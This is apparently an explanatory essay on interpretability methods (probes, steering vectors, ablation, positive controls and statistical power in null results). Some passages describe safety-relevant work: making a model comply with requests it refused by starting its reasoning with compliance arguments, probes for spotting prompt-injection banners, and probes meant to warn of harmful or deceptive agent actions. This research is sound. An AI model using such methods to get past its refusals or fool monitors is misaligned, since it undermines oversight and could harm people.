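For example, suppose an activation has two entries. The first averages 1 higher for favourable reviews than for unfavourable ones, and the second averages the same for both. Within each class, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in the two entries has a correlation of 0.9. The difference in means is (1, 0), and a probe along it has an AUROC of 0.76. A probe with weights (1, −0.9) uses the second entry to estimate the noise in the first and subtracts it, which raises the AUROC to 0.95.

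The probe that classifies better is a worse choice for steering. Steering with it lowers the second entry, although favourable reviews don't have lower values there. Only 74 per cent of the probe's length lies along the direction in which the classes differ, and the rest disturbs something else. With thousands of entries, the share along that direction can be much smaller.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using truthfulness and sentiment. They computed a series of directions

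w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ measures how the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction corrects strongly for that variation, like the better probe in the example. When λ is very large, it is simply the difference in means. They compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so no direction could win just by disturbing the model more.

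The researchers repeated the test at ten depths, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and feature. In 59 of them, the directions that steered best were at least as close to the difference in means as the directions that probed best. For sentiment, a direction in between had a 27 to 56 per cent larger effect than the difference in means, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for probing and steering.

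If steering with probe weights fails, the first alternative to try is the difference in means. *Stories in Space* used probe weights, so its failure to steer at a single layer may have come from the choice of vector as well as from using only one layer. It isn't clear which kind of vector the temporal-preference study used. The researchers define the vector in their methods as the difference in means, with a length of 30.30, but elsewhere they describe it as the probe's direction.

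### Why a vector works on some inputs and not others

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount, wherever it started. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that this ignores how much of the behaviour the model already shows. Suppose a model refuses any request whose activation is at least 5 units along a refusal direction, and three requests start at 1, 4 and 6. Adding 2 units changes only the response to the second, because the first stays below the threshold and the model was already refusing the third. The direction therefore appears to have no effect on two of the requests, although it controls refusal in all three.

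One remedy is to set the activation's position along the direction instead of shifting it. If u is the direction scaled to length 1, replacing h with

h − (h·u)u + cu

puts every activation at c, wherever it started. Setting c to 5 or more would make the model refuse all three requests.

In an experiment on "I don't know" answers, Sadeghi and Becker found that steering worked much better on some inputs than on others. They asked each of their three models 4,000 factual questions, took its most probable answer and then sampled five more. Where none of the six answers was correct, they called the error uncertain if the model repeated its first answer in at most two of the five samples, and confident if it did so in at least four. Steering towards "unknown" made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on uncertain errors, but only 2 to 5 points more often on confident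 ones. If the researchers had tested only confident errors, the steering vector would have seemed to have little effect.

An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. If a vector raises a score by 10 points on half the prompts and lowers it by 10 on the other half, the average change is zero. A report of failed steering should therefore give the spread of effects across prompts as well as the average.

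### Removing a feature and measuring at one token

Researchers also intervene by removing, or ablating, a feature. Often they find the feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction has a unit called a latent, which is active at some tokens and zero at the others. To ablate a latent, researchers subtract its contribution from the activation, then measure how much the model's next-word predictions change. At a token where the latent is zero, they subtract nothing, so the effect is zero whatever the latent does at other tokens.

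The usual solution is to measure at the token where the latent is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, shows that this token depends on the autoencoder. He trained six autoencoders on each of two small Gemma models. All six started from the same weights, so that the same latent could be compared across them, and each differed in one training choice. On average, a latent's most active token was the same in two autoencoders only 13.9 per cent of the time for Gemma-2-2B and 11.3 per cent for Gemma-3-1B.

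This made the latents' effects seem to depend on the autoencoder. With each autoencoder's own tokens, differences between autoencoders on particular latents accounted for 7.6 per cent of the variance in measured effects on Gemma-2-2B and 11.9 per cent on Gemma-3-1B. When Noël measured the same latents at shared tokens, the figures fell to 0.0 and 2.4 per cent.

He found that differences between tokens for the same latent accounted for 67.4 per cent of the variance, more than the latent, the autoencoder and their interaction combined. Two measurements of one latent at different tokens would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.33. If each measurement were instead an average over six tokens, the correlation would rise to about 0.74. Choosing a better single token is difficult, because a token's position in the text and the latent's activity at that token explained only 0.5 per cent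 of the differences between tokens.

Noël measured effect sizes and did not ask whether any feature was absent. But a researcher might report a small effect at one token as a null result, and his figures suggest that she could often find a larger one at another token. Both models belong to one family, so the percentages may differ in other families.

The size of the intervention also matters, because removing a very active latent changes the activation more. In one comparison, rarely active latents from a trained autoencoder had 0.68 times the effect of similar latents from a random one. After Noël divided each effect by the size of the change to the activation, the ratio was 1.69, which reversed the conclusion.

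### What a probe and an intervention show together

Probes and steering can fail for different reasons, so it helps to consider their results together.

| Probe | Steering | What the two results support |
|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Changes the output | The feature is present, and pushing the activations in this direction affects the output. |
| Above chance | No effect | The feature is present. The model may not use it, or the vector, token, layer or strength may be wrong. |
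| At chance | Changes the output | The probe may have missed the feature, or the vector may work in some other way. |
| At chance | No effect | Very little, if both tests used the same labels, token and layer. |

Even together, successful probing and steering don't show that a model relies on a feature in ordinary use. In the temporal-preference study, probes could detect long-term thinking and steering could increase it. Yet when a deadline of one to five years ruled out the long-term investment, the model still chose it about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option came first.

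If a probe performs at chance but steering works, the researcher should check where the steering vector came from. A vector built from the same labels, token and layer as the failed probe may be mostly noise, and long random vectors can also change a model's output. In the emotion study, random vectors at four layers lowered the probability of joy by about 0.10. Only an effect clearly larger than that of random vectors of the same length would suggest that the probe had missed something.

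When probing and steering both fail, the two failures often have a single cause, so together they are weaker evidence that the feature is absent than they seem. If the labels are wrong, or the token comes before the text determines the feature, the probe can't learn the feature and the steering vector won't represent it. Repeating the steering with a vector from a different token and layer is a more independent test than trying more strengths of the same vector.

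## Checking that the measurement could have found the feature

A researcher may try several labels, tokens and layers and still find that her probe performs no better than chance. Either the feature is absent or her set-up can't detect features of this kind. To decide between the two, she can use the same set-up to measure a feature she knows is present, and work out the weakest signal her test could have detected.

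### A known feature at the same token

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a measurement that failed such a check. It was meant to test whether OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, draws on moral concepts when it refuses a request. Reblitz-Richardson computed difference-in-means directions from texts with moral content. These directions span a three-dimensional subspace, and the measurement is the fraction of another direction's length that lies in it. A low fraction for the refusal direction would suggest that refusal has little to do with those moral concepts.

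For the positive control, Reblitz-Richardson left out one moral direction at a time and measured it against the others. At the token just before the model's reply, where the refusal direction is read, the known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47. Random directions, drawn to vary as the activations do, had a 95th percentile of 0.557. The measurement couldn't distinguish a moral direction from a random one at this token, so a low score for refusal there would not have shown that refusal is unrelated to morality.

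The measurement failed because activations at this token vary in only a few directions. The participation ratio measures how many:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ),

where each λ is the variance of the activations along one of their main directions of variation. If four directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 4. If the four variances are 9, 1, 1 and 1, it is 144/84, or about 1.7. At the token before the reply, OLMo-3's activations have a ratio of 14.7, although each contains 4,096 numbers.

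A random direction in a space of D equally used dimensions has, on average, k/D of its squared length in any given k-dimensional subspace, so the typical fraction of its length is about √(k/D). With k = 3 and D = 4,096, this is 0.03, and a score of 0.4 would be striking. With D = 14.7, it is 0.45, the same as the score of the known moral directions. The positive control worked at the words of the request, where the participation ratio was between 40 and 63 and a random direction would typically score 0.22 to 0.27.

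In the other three models, the participation ratio just before the reply was also low, between about 9 and 13. But in one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, the known moral directions scored 0.53 and the random baseline was 0.48, so the control succeeded despite the low ratio. A low ratio is therefore a reason to run the control but can't replace it. A low ratio also doesn't mean that a trained probe will fail at that token, because a probe can use a direction in which the activations vary very little.

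For tokens with a low ratio, Reblitz-Richardson recommends comparing two directions by their cosine. In OLMo-3, the cosine between the refusal direction and one for moral judgement was 0.10, compared with a 95th percentile of 0.41 for random pairs. The paper describes this as active separation, which seems too strong, because if the random cosines follow a bell curve, more than a third of random pairs would be at least as close to perpendicular.

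All this evidence comes from one author's research programme on four models, and nobody has replicated it elsewhere. Reblitz-Richardson also points out that the paper includes only the failures that someone caught, so the number the checks missed is unknown.

The same kind of control works for probes. If a sarcasm probe trained on 400 texts fails at the last token in layer 16, the researcher can train a sentiment probe on the same texts, at the same token and layer, with the same penalty on large weights. If the sentiment probe also fails in a model that classifies reviews well, the token index may be wrong or the penalty too strong.

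### How weak a signal could the test detect?

A set-up can pass its positive controls and still miss a weak feature. In the physiological recordings from *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion and sound, the controls succeeded for individual participants, but a later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

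The relevant quantity is statistical power, the probability that a test gives a significant result when the effect is real. Suppose a researcher tests one probe, chosen in advance, on 100 balanced examples. As before, she needs 59 correct answers for a significant result. If the probe's true accuracy is 55 per cent, she will get that many only 24 per cent of the time, and if it is 60 per cent, 62 per cent of the time. Power reaches 80 per cent, the usual target, at a true accuracy of 62.6 per cent. More test examples lower that figure:

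| Balanced test examples | Correct answers needed | True accuracy at which power is 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59 | 62.6% |
| 400 | 217 | 56.2% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 54.0% |

The range of accuracies that a null result rules out also depends on the probe's score. If the probe gets 50 of the 100 examples right, the upper 95 per cent limit for its true accuracy is about 59 per cent. If it gets 58 right, the result is still not significant, but the limit is about 66 per cent, so the probe could be fairly useful.

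AUROC is slightly more sensitive because it uses the probe's scores rather than just its yes-or-no answers. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the formula that Hai and Li use gives 80 per cent power at a true AUROC of about 0.64. For bell-shaped scores, this AUROC corresponds to an accuracy of about 60 per cent.

These figures concern the accuracy of the probe that the researcher actually fitted, which may be much worse than the best possible probe. Suppose that the two classes are two standard deviations apart in a space of 4,096 dimensions with equal noise in each. The best linear probe would be right 84 per cent of the time. A difference-in-means direction estimated from n balanced training examples reduces the separation s to

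s² / √(s² + 4 × 4,096/n).

With 100 training examples, the separation falls from 2 to 0.31 and the accuracy to 56 per cent. A test on 100 examples would miss this feature about two times in three, even though a better-trained probe could read it easily. With 1,000 training examples the accuracy is 67 per cent, and with 10,000 it is 80 per cent. Real activations don't have equal noise in every dimension, so the figures for a real model could be better or worse. Because accuracy depends on the number of training examples, the positive control needs the same number as the probe it is checking.

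The control feature is usually stronger than the one in doubt, so it helps to have a weak control as well. A researcher can make one by planting a signal in the stored activations. She assigns labels at random, adds a small multiple of a random direction to every positive example, and trains the probe as usual. By repeating this with smaller and smaller multiples, she finds the weakest signal that her set-up detects reliably. The method tests only for signals along a direction, and it doesn't reveal wrong labels.

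If 100 test texts are 20 texts with five paraphrases each, they contain less information than 100 separate texts, and the table above is too optimistic. Adding examples also doesn't help when an intervention targets an outcome that has no room to change, as may happen. Reblitz-Richardson tried to change refusals in Llama-3.1-8B by copying activations between prompts, and got erratic results. The model already refused 83 to 100 per cent of the requests, so the refusal rate had little room to rise. The same copying did shift the model's moral judgements consistently, which showed that the intervention worked and that refusal was the wrong outcome to measure.

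A stronger intervention reversed a null result in GPT-OSS-20B. Reblitz-Richardson began the model's reasoning with arguments for complying with seven requests that it normally refused, and it still refused them all. That result is compatible with a true compliance rate as high as 35 per cent. The strongest in a graded series of arguments made the model comply with 6 of 10 such requests, and with 5 of 10 when the experiment was repeated.

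### Control tasks

A researcher who responds to a null result by trying larger probes and more settings becomes more likely to report a feature that the model doesn't have. She needs to correct for the number of settings she tried and check that any success comes from the model rather than from the probe.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a task that it can only learn by memorising. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. A word then has the same tag wherever it appears, but the tag has nothing to do with grammar. They call the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones the probe's selectivity. In ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks, they found:

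| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 on random ones, so its high score is weak evidence that the model represents grammar. The first layer has higher accuracy but the second has higher selectivity, probably because a probe can more easily identify the word itself from the first layer and so memorise its tag.

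A control task gives each word a fixed random tag, so a probe can learn the tags by recognising words, which it can't do with shuffled labels. This also makes control tasks useful for judging null results. If a linear probe learns most of 45 arbitrary tags, it can learn from these activations, and its failure on another feature is more informative. If it fails on both, the set-up may be at fault.

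Pimentel and colleagues object that random tags make an unnatural task. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. By this measure, a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule scores worse than one that reaches the same accuracy with little data and a simple rule.

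Researchers can adapt a control task to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often when the activation comes from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

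### A reasoning probe and the format of the task

Control tasks don't protect against aliasing. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction is choosing the best explanation). They used 250 problems of each kind, and took each kind from a different benchmark. At layer 32 of 40, the probe was right every time.

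But every deductive problem came from one benchmark, and the other two kinds also came from one benchmark each. A probe for identifying the benchmark also scored 100 per cent, so the perfect score is no evidence that the model represents kinds of reasoning.

Sahoo and colleagues go further and conclude that the separation comes entirely from the format. They used a regression to subtract from each activation whatever the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response could predict. A probe on what remained scored about 33.5 per cent, where chance is 33.3. They concede that this step may remove real signal along with the format, but it would remove nearly all of the linear signal in any model. Each of the three benchmarks corresponds to a different kind of reasoning, so subtracting what the benchmark predicts makes the average activations for the three kinds almost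 equal, and even a model with a perfect representation of deduction would give the same null result.

Another result in the study suggests that one of its classifiers didn't work. Given only the number of answer options, it scored 33.3 per cent. The abductive problems have two options and the others have four, so a working classifier should identify all the abductive problems and half of the rest, for a score of 66.7 per cent. This test could have served as a positive control.

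They also tried steering on at most 15 problems, with 20 random directions for comparison, and found no significant effect (p = 0.286). With 20 random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the result could be significant only if the steering vector had a larger effect than all of them. The study therefore shows that the reasoning probe's score can't be interpreted, but not that the model lacks the feature. A decisive test would use problems from one source, in one format, that require different kinds of reasoning.

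*The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* uses a control closer to this. Its probe distinguished ordinary screenshots from those with a malicious instruction in a visible banner, with an AUROC of 0.998. The result was about the same when the banner's text was scrambled, and a direct comparison didn't reliably separate the two banners. So the probe's success isn't evidence that the model recognised the attack, though the experimenters note that this doesn't prove the attack's meaning is absent from the activations.

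### Random and scrambled directions

Steering needs similar controls. Reblitz-Richardson at first found that adding a harm direction changed 23 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers in a version of the reply-inversion test. In a later run with matched controls, the harm direction changed no answers at either of two strengths, while random directions of the same length changed up to 61 per cent at one strength and up to 83 per cent at the other. Most answers had initially favoured "harmful" or "safe" by only a small margin, which the random directions disrupted, so counting changed answers was a poor measure of the harm direction's effect. Both strengths were also very large (half the activation's length and its full length), so a smaller push might still have a specific effect.

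Beating random directions may not be enough either. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an expert recommended a wrong answer. This made three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then found a direction for the recommended answer and intervened on it while the model explained its choice. In the strongest case, the effect was clearly larger than that of a comparable random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect, so most of it came from the fitting procedure or from where the intervention was applied, not from the recommended answer.

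A test that rejects every fake feature can still be wrong about the features it accepts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labelled sparse-autoencoder latents by the words they respond to most strongly. The labelling test rejected all 16 fake latents. When the experimenters ablated the latents that passed, only 45 per cent affected predictions of the labelled word specifically, compared with 0.5 per cent of matched controls. The other 55 per cent may have the wrong label, or the ablation test may have missed a real effect, so the ablation test needs its own positive control.

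### Can a probe detect an action in advance?

Some null results may reflect a real limit. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, asked whether probes can warn of a harmful action before a model takes it. They report three negative results:

- A direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from its base version never crossed its alarm threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe reply.
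- Probes on Llama-3.1-8B identified the topic of a prompt almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), but the best probe for the model's later behaviour reached 0.801. Probes trained on one topic failed to beat the baseline on another in five of six cases.
- Emotion directions in Gemma-3-27B could not distinguish two scenarios before the point where their texts first differed, and steering with them was hard to tell apart from steering with directions for cats or the weather.

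The evidence for a limit is uneven. In Gemma, the activations before the first token that differs have to be identical, as in the paired statements about cities. The Qwen result is only a miss rate at one threshold, so, like the Gemini probe results, it doesn't show how well the direction ranks cases. The Llama result is the most relevant, but its AUROC of 0.801 is far above chance. The poor transfer could come from training on a single topic, as with truth probes.

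We can't tell whether this is a limit of the models or of the measurements without knowing which choices the researchers varied. They used three methods and three model families, but paired each method with a different model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. For Llama, they report one readout position in the abstract, the last token of an unsafe opening they had written for the model's reply. They mention no comparison of tokens, layers or pooling rules there. Their case would be stronger with those comparisons and with probes trained on several topics at once.

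There is, however, a reason to expect some limit. If a model chooses its words with some randomness, its activations before the reply can determine only the probability of a harmful action. Suppose that probability is 70 per cent on half of the prompts and 30 per cent on the other half. A probe that knows the probabilities exactly has an AUROC of

0.7 × 0.7 + ½(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.70.

A probe's score can have a ceiling below 1 that no choice of token or layer could raise. Researchers could estimate this ceiling by sampling many replies to each prompt, then compare the probe's score with it instead of with 1.

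*Goal-Drift Probes* reports much better advance warning in another setting. Its probes predicted three steps ahead whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B would fail a simulated household task, with an AUROC of 0.989. After the experimenters removed the step number from the activations, the AUROC was still at least 0.939 at every layer. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because the probes could be detecting that the agent is already in a bad situation. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) describes a design that would help settle the question. It marks the first step at which an agent's behaviour reveals deception or honesty, and studies activations from different layers, steps and tokens before that point.

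### Auditing a published null result

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a null result in enough detail to check. The researchers studied why language models often fail to correct their own mistakes. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. Chat formats give each message a role, such as user, tool or system. The researchers then repeated the claim in a message with another role, and counted how often the model explicitly rejected it.

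On 30 maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim 16.7 per cent of the time when the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and 70.0 per cent of the time when a system message presented it as a memory. To look for an internal cause, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe to predict whether the model would reject the claim. The probe's accuracy was 0.573, the same as always predicting "not rejected".

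The experiment varied the role and the problem, but the probe used only one setting of nearly everything else:

| Choice | What Chen and colleagues used | What they did not try |
|---|---|---|
| Text | the repeated claim and the instruction to check | the whole conversation |
| Token | the average over all tokens | the end of the claim, or the last token before the reply |
| Layer | the final one | every earlier layer |
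| Label | whether the model explicitly rejected the claim | whether the claim was false |
| Data | 30 problems in five versions each | more problems |
| Model | Qwen2.5-72B | the other open-weight models in the study |

The choice of text may matter most. The labels come from full conversations, but the activations come from a separate run on the last messages alone, without the problem or the model's earlier reasoning. If anything in that omitted text influenced whether the model rejected the claim, the probe could not use it. Averaging over all tokens could also have diluted a signal at one of them.

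The published figures also contain a positive control, and the probe fails it. The model rejected the claim in 5, 12, 13, 13 and 21 of the 30 problems, depending on the version. Predicting "rejected" for the last version and "not rejected" for the others would be right in 25 + 18 + 17 + 17 + 21 = 98 of 150 cases, or 65 per cent. That prediction requires only the role, which is part of the text the model received, and Chen and colleagues found that changing the role shifted the average activation slightly. A probe that could use the role would therefore have beaten 57.3 per cent. This one evidently didn't, so its failure to detect anything subtler is weak evidence.

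An accuracy exactly equal to the baseline suggests the probe may have predicted "not rejected" every time. This can happen when the activations are very similar and the penalty on large weights is strong. It is plausible here because the cosine distance between versions was only about 0.02. An AUROC or a count of each type of prediction would show whether it happened.

Power was low as well. Against a baseline of 57.3 per cent, a probe needs at least 97 correct answers out of 150 to reach significance, and the test has 80 per cent power only if the probe's true accuracy is about 68 per cent or higher. Even these figures are for 150 independent cases, and there were only 30 problems.

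Chen and colleagues don't claim that the model lacks an internal signal. They describe the result as partial, and say that finding the cause would take a probe at each layer or activation patching, for which they lacked the computing memory. Three measurements would be good next steps:

1. **Predict the role from the same 150 vectors.** This needs no new runs of the model. If the same kind of probe can't do much better than 20 per cent on five versions, the null result reflects the set-up.
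2. **Probe the full conversations at every layer.** The tokens to try are the last one of the claim, the last one of the instruction to check, and the last one before the reply. Scores should compare rejected and accepted claims within one role, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting the role. With the 21 rejections and 9 acceptances in the memory version, AUROC has 80 per cent power only at about 0.79. With ten times as many problems, that falls to about 0.59. A second probe, trained on matched true and false claims, would test whether the model represents the error even when it doesn't mention it.
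3. **Copy activations between roles.** Chen and colleagues also tested a version that repeats the claim inside the model's own reasoning, and the model rejected it 23.3 per cent of the time. The words of the claim are the same as in the memory version, so one can copy the activations at those words from the memory run into the reasoning run, one layer at a time. If the rejection rate rises towards 70 per cent, those activations carry the difference. Copying from the memory run of a different problem would serve as a control.

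The second measurement is the most likely to overturn the null result, but the first should come before it because it takes only minutes.

### Reporting a null result

Readers can judge a null result only if they know what the set-up could have detected. If nobody ran a positive control, it is better to say so. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn theories into programs, rules out two technical explanations for its null result, then states that the smallest detectable effect is unknown without a positive control.

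The right-hand column below is an invented report of a failed search for sarcasm in film reviews.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Labels | sarcastic or not, and a second description by degree; 5 per cent of a hand-checked sample were wrong |
| Tokens and pooling | the last word, the full stop, the last token before the reply, and the average |
| Layers | all 32 |
| Settings tried, and how one was chosen | 256; the best on 400 validation reviews |
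| Data | 2,000 training and 400 test reviews, balanced, with no paraphrases shared between them |
| Strong positive control | favourable or unfavourable, same setting and sample size: 91 per cent |
| Weak positive control | a planted signal readable with 58 per cent accuracy: detected in 94 of 100 repeats |
| Smallest accuracy with 80 per cent power | 56.2 per cent |
| Result | 204 of 400 correct; upper 95 per cent limit 55.2 per cent |
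| Not tried | nonlinear probes, other models, reviews longer than 200 words |
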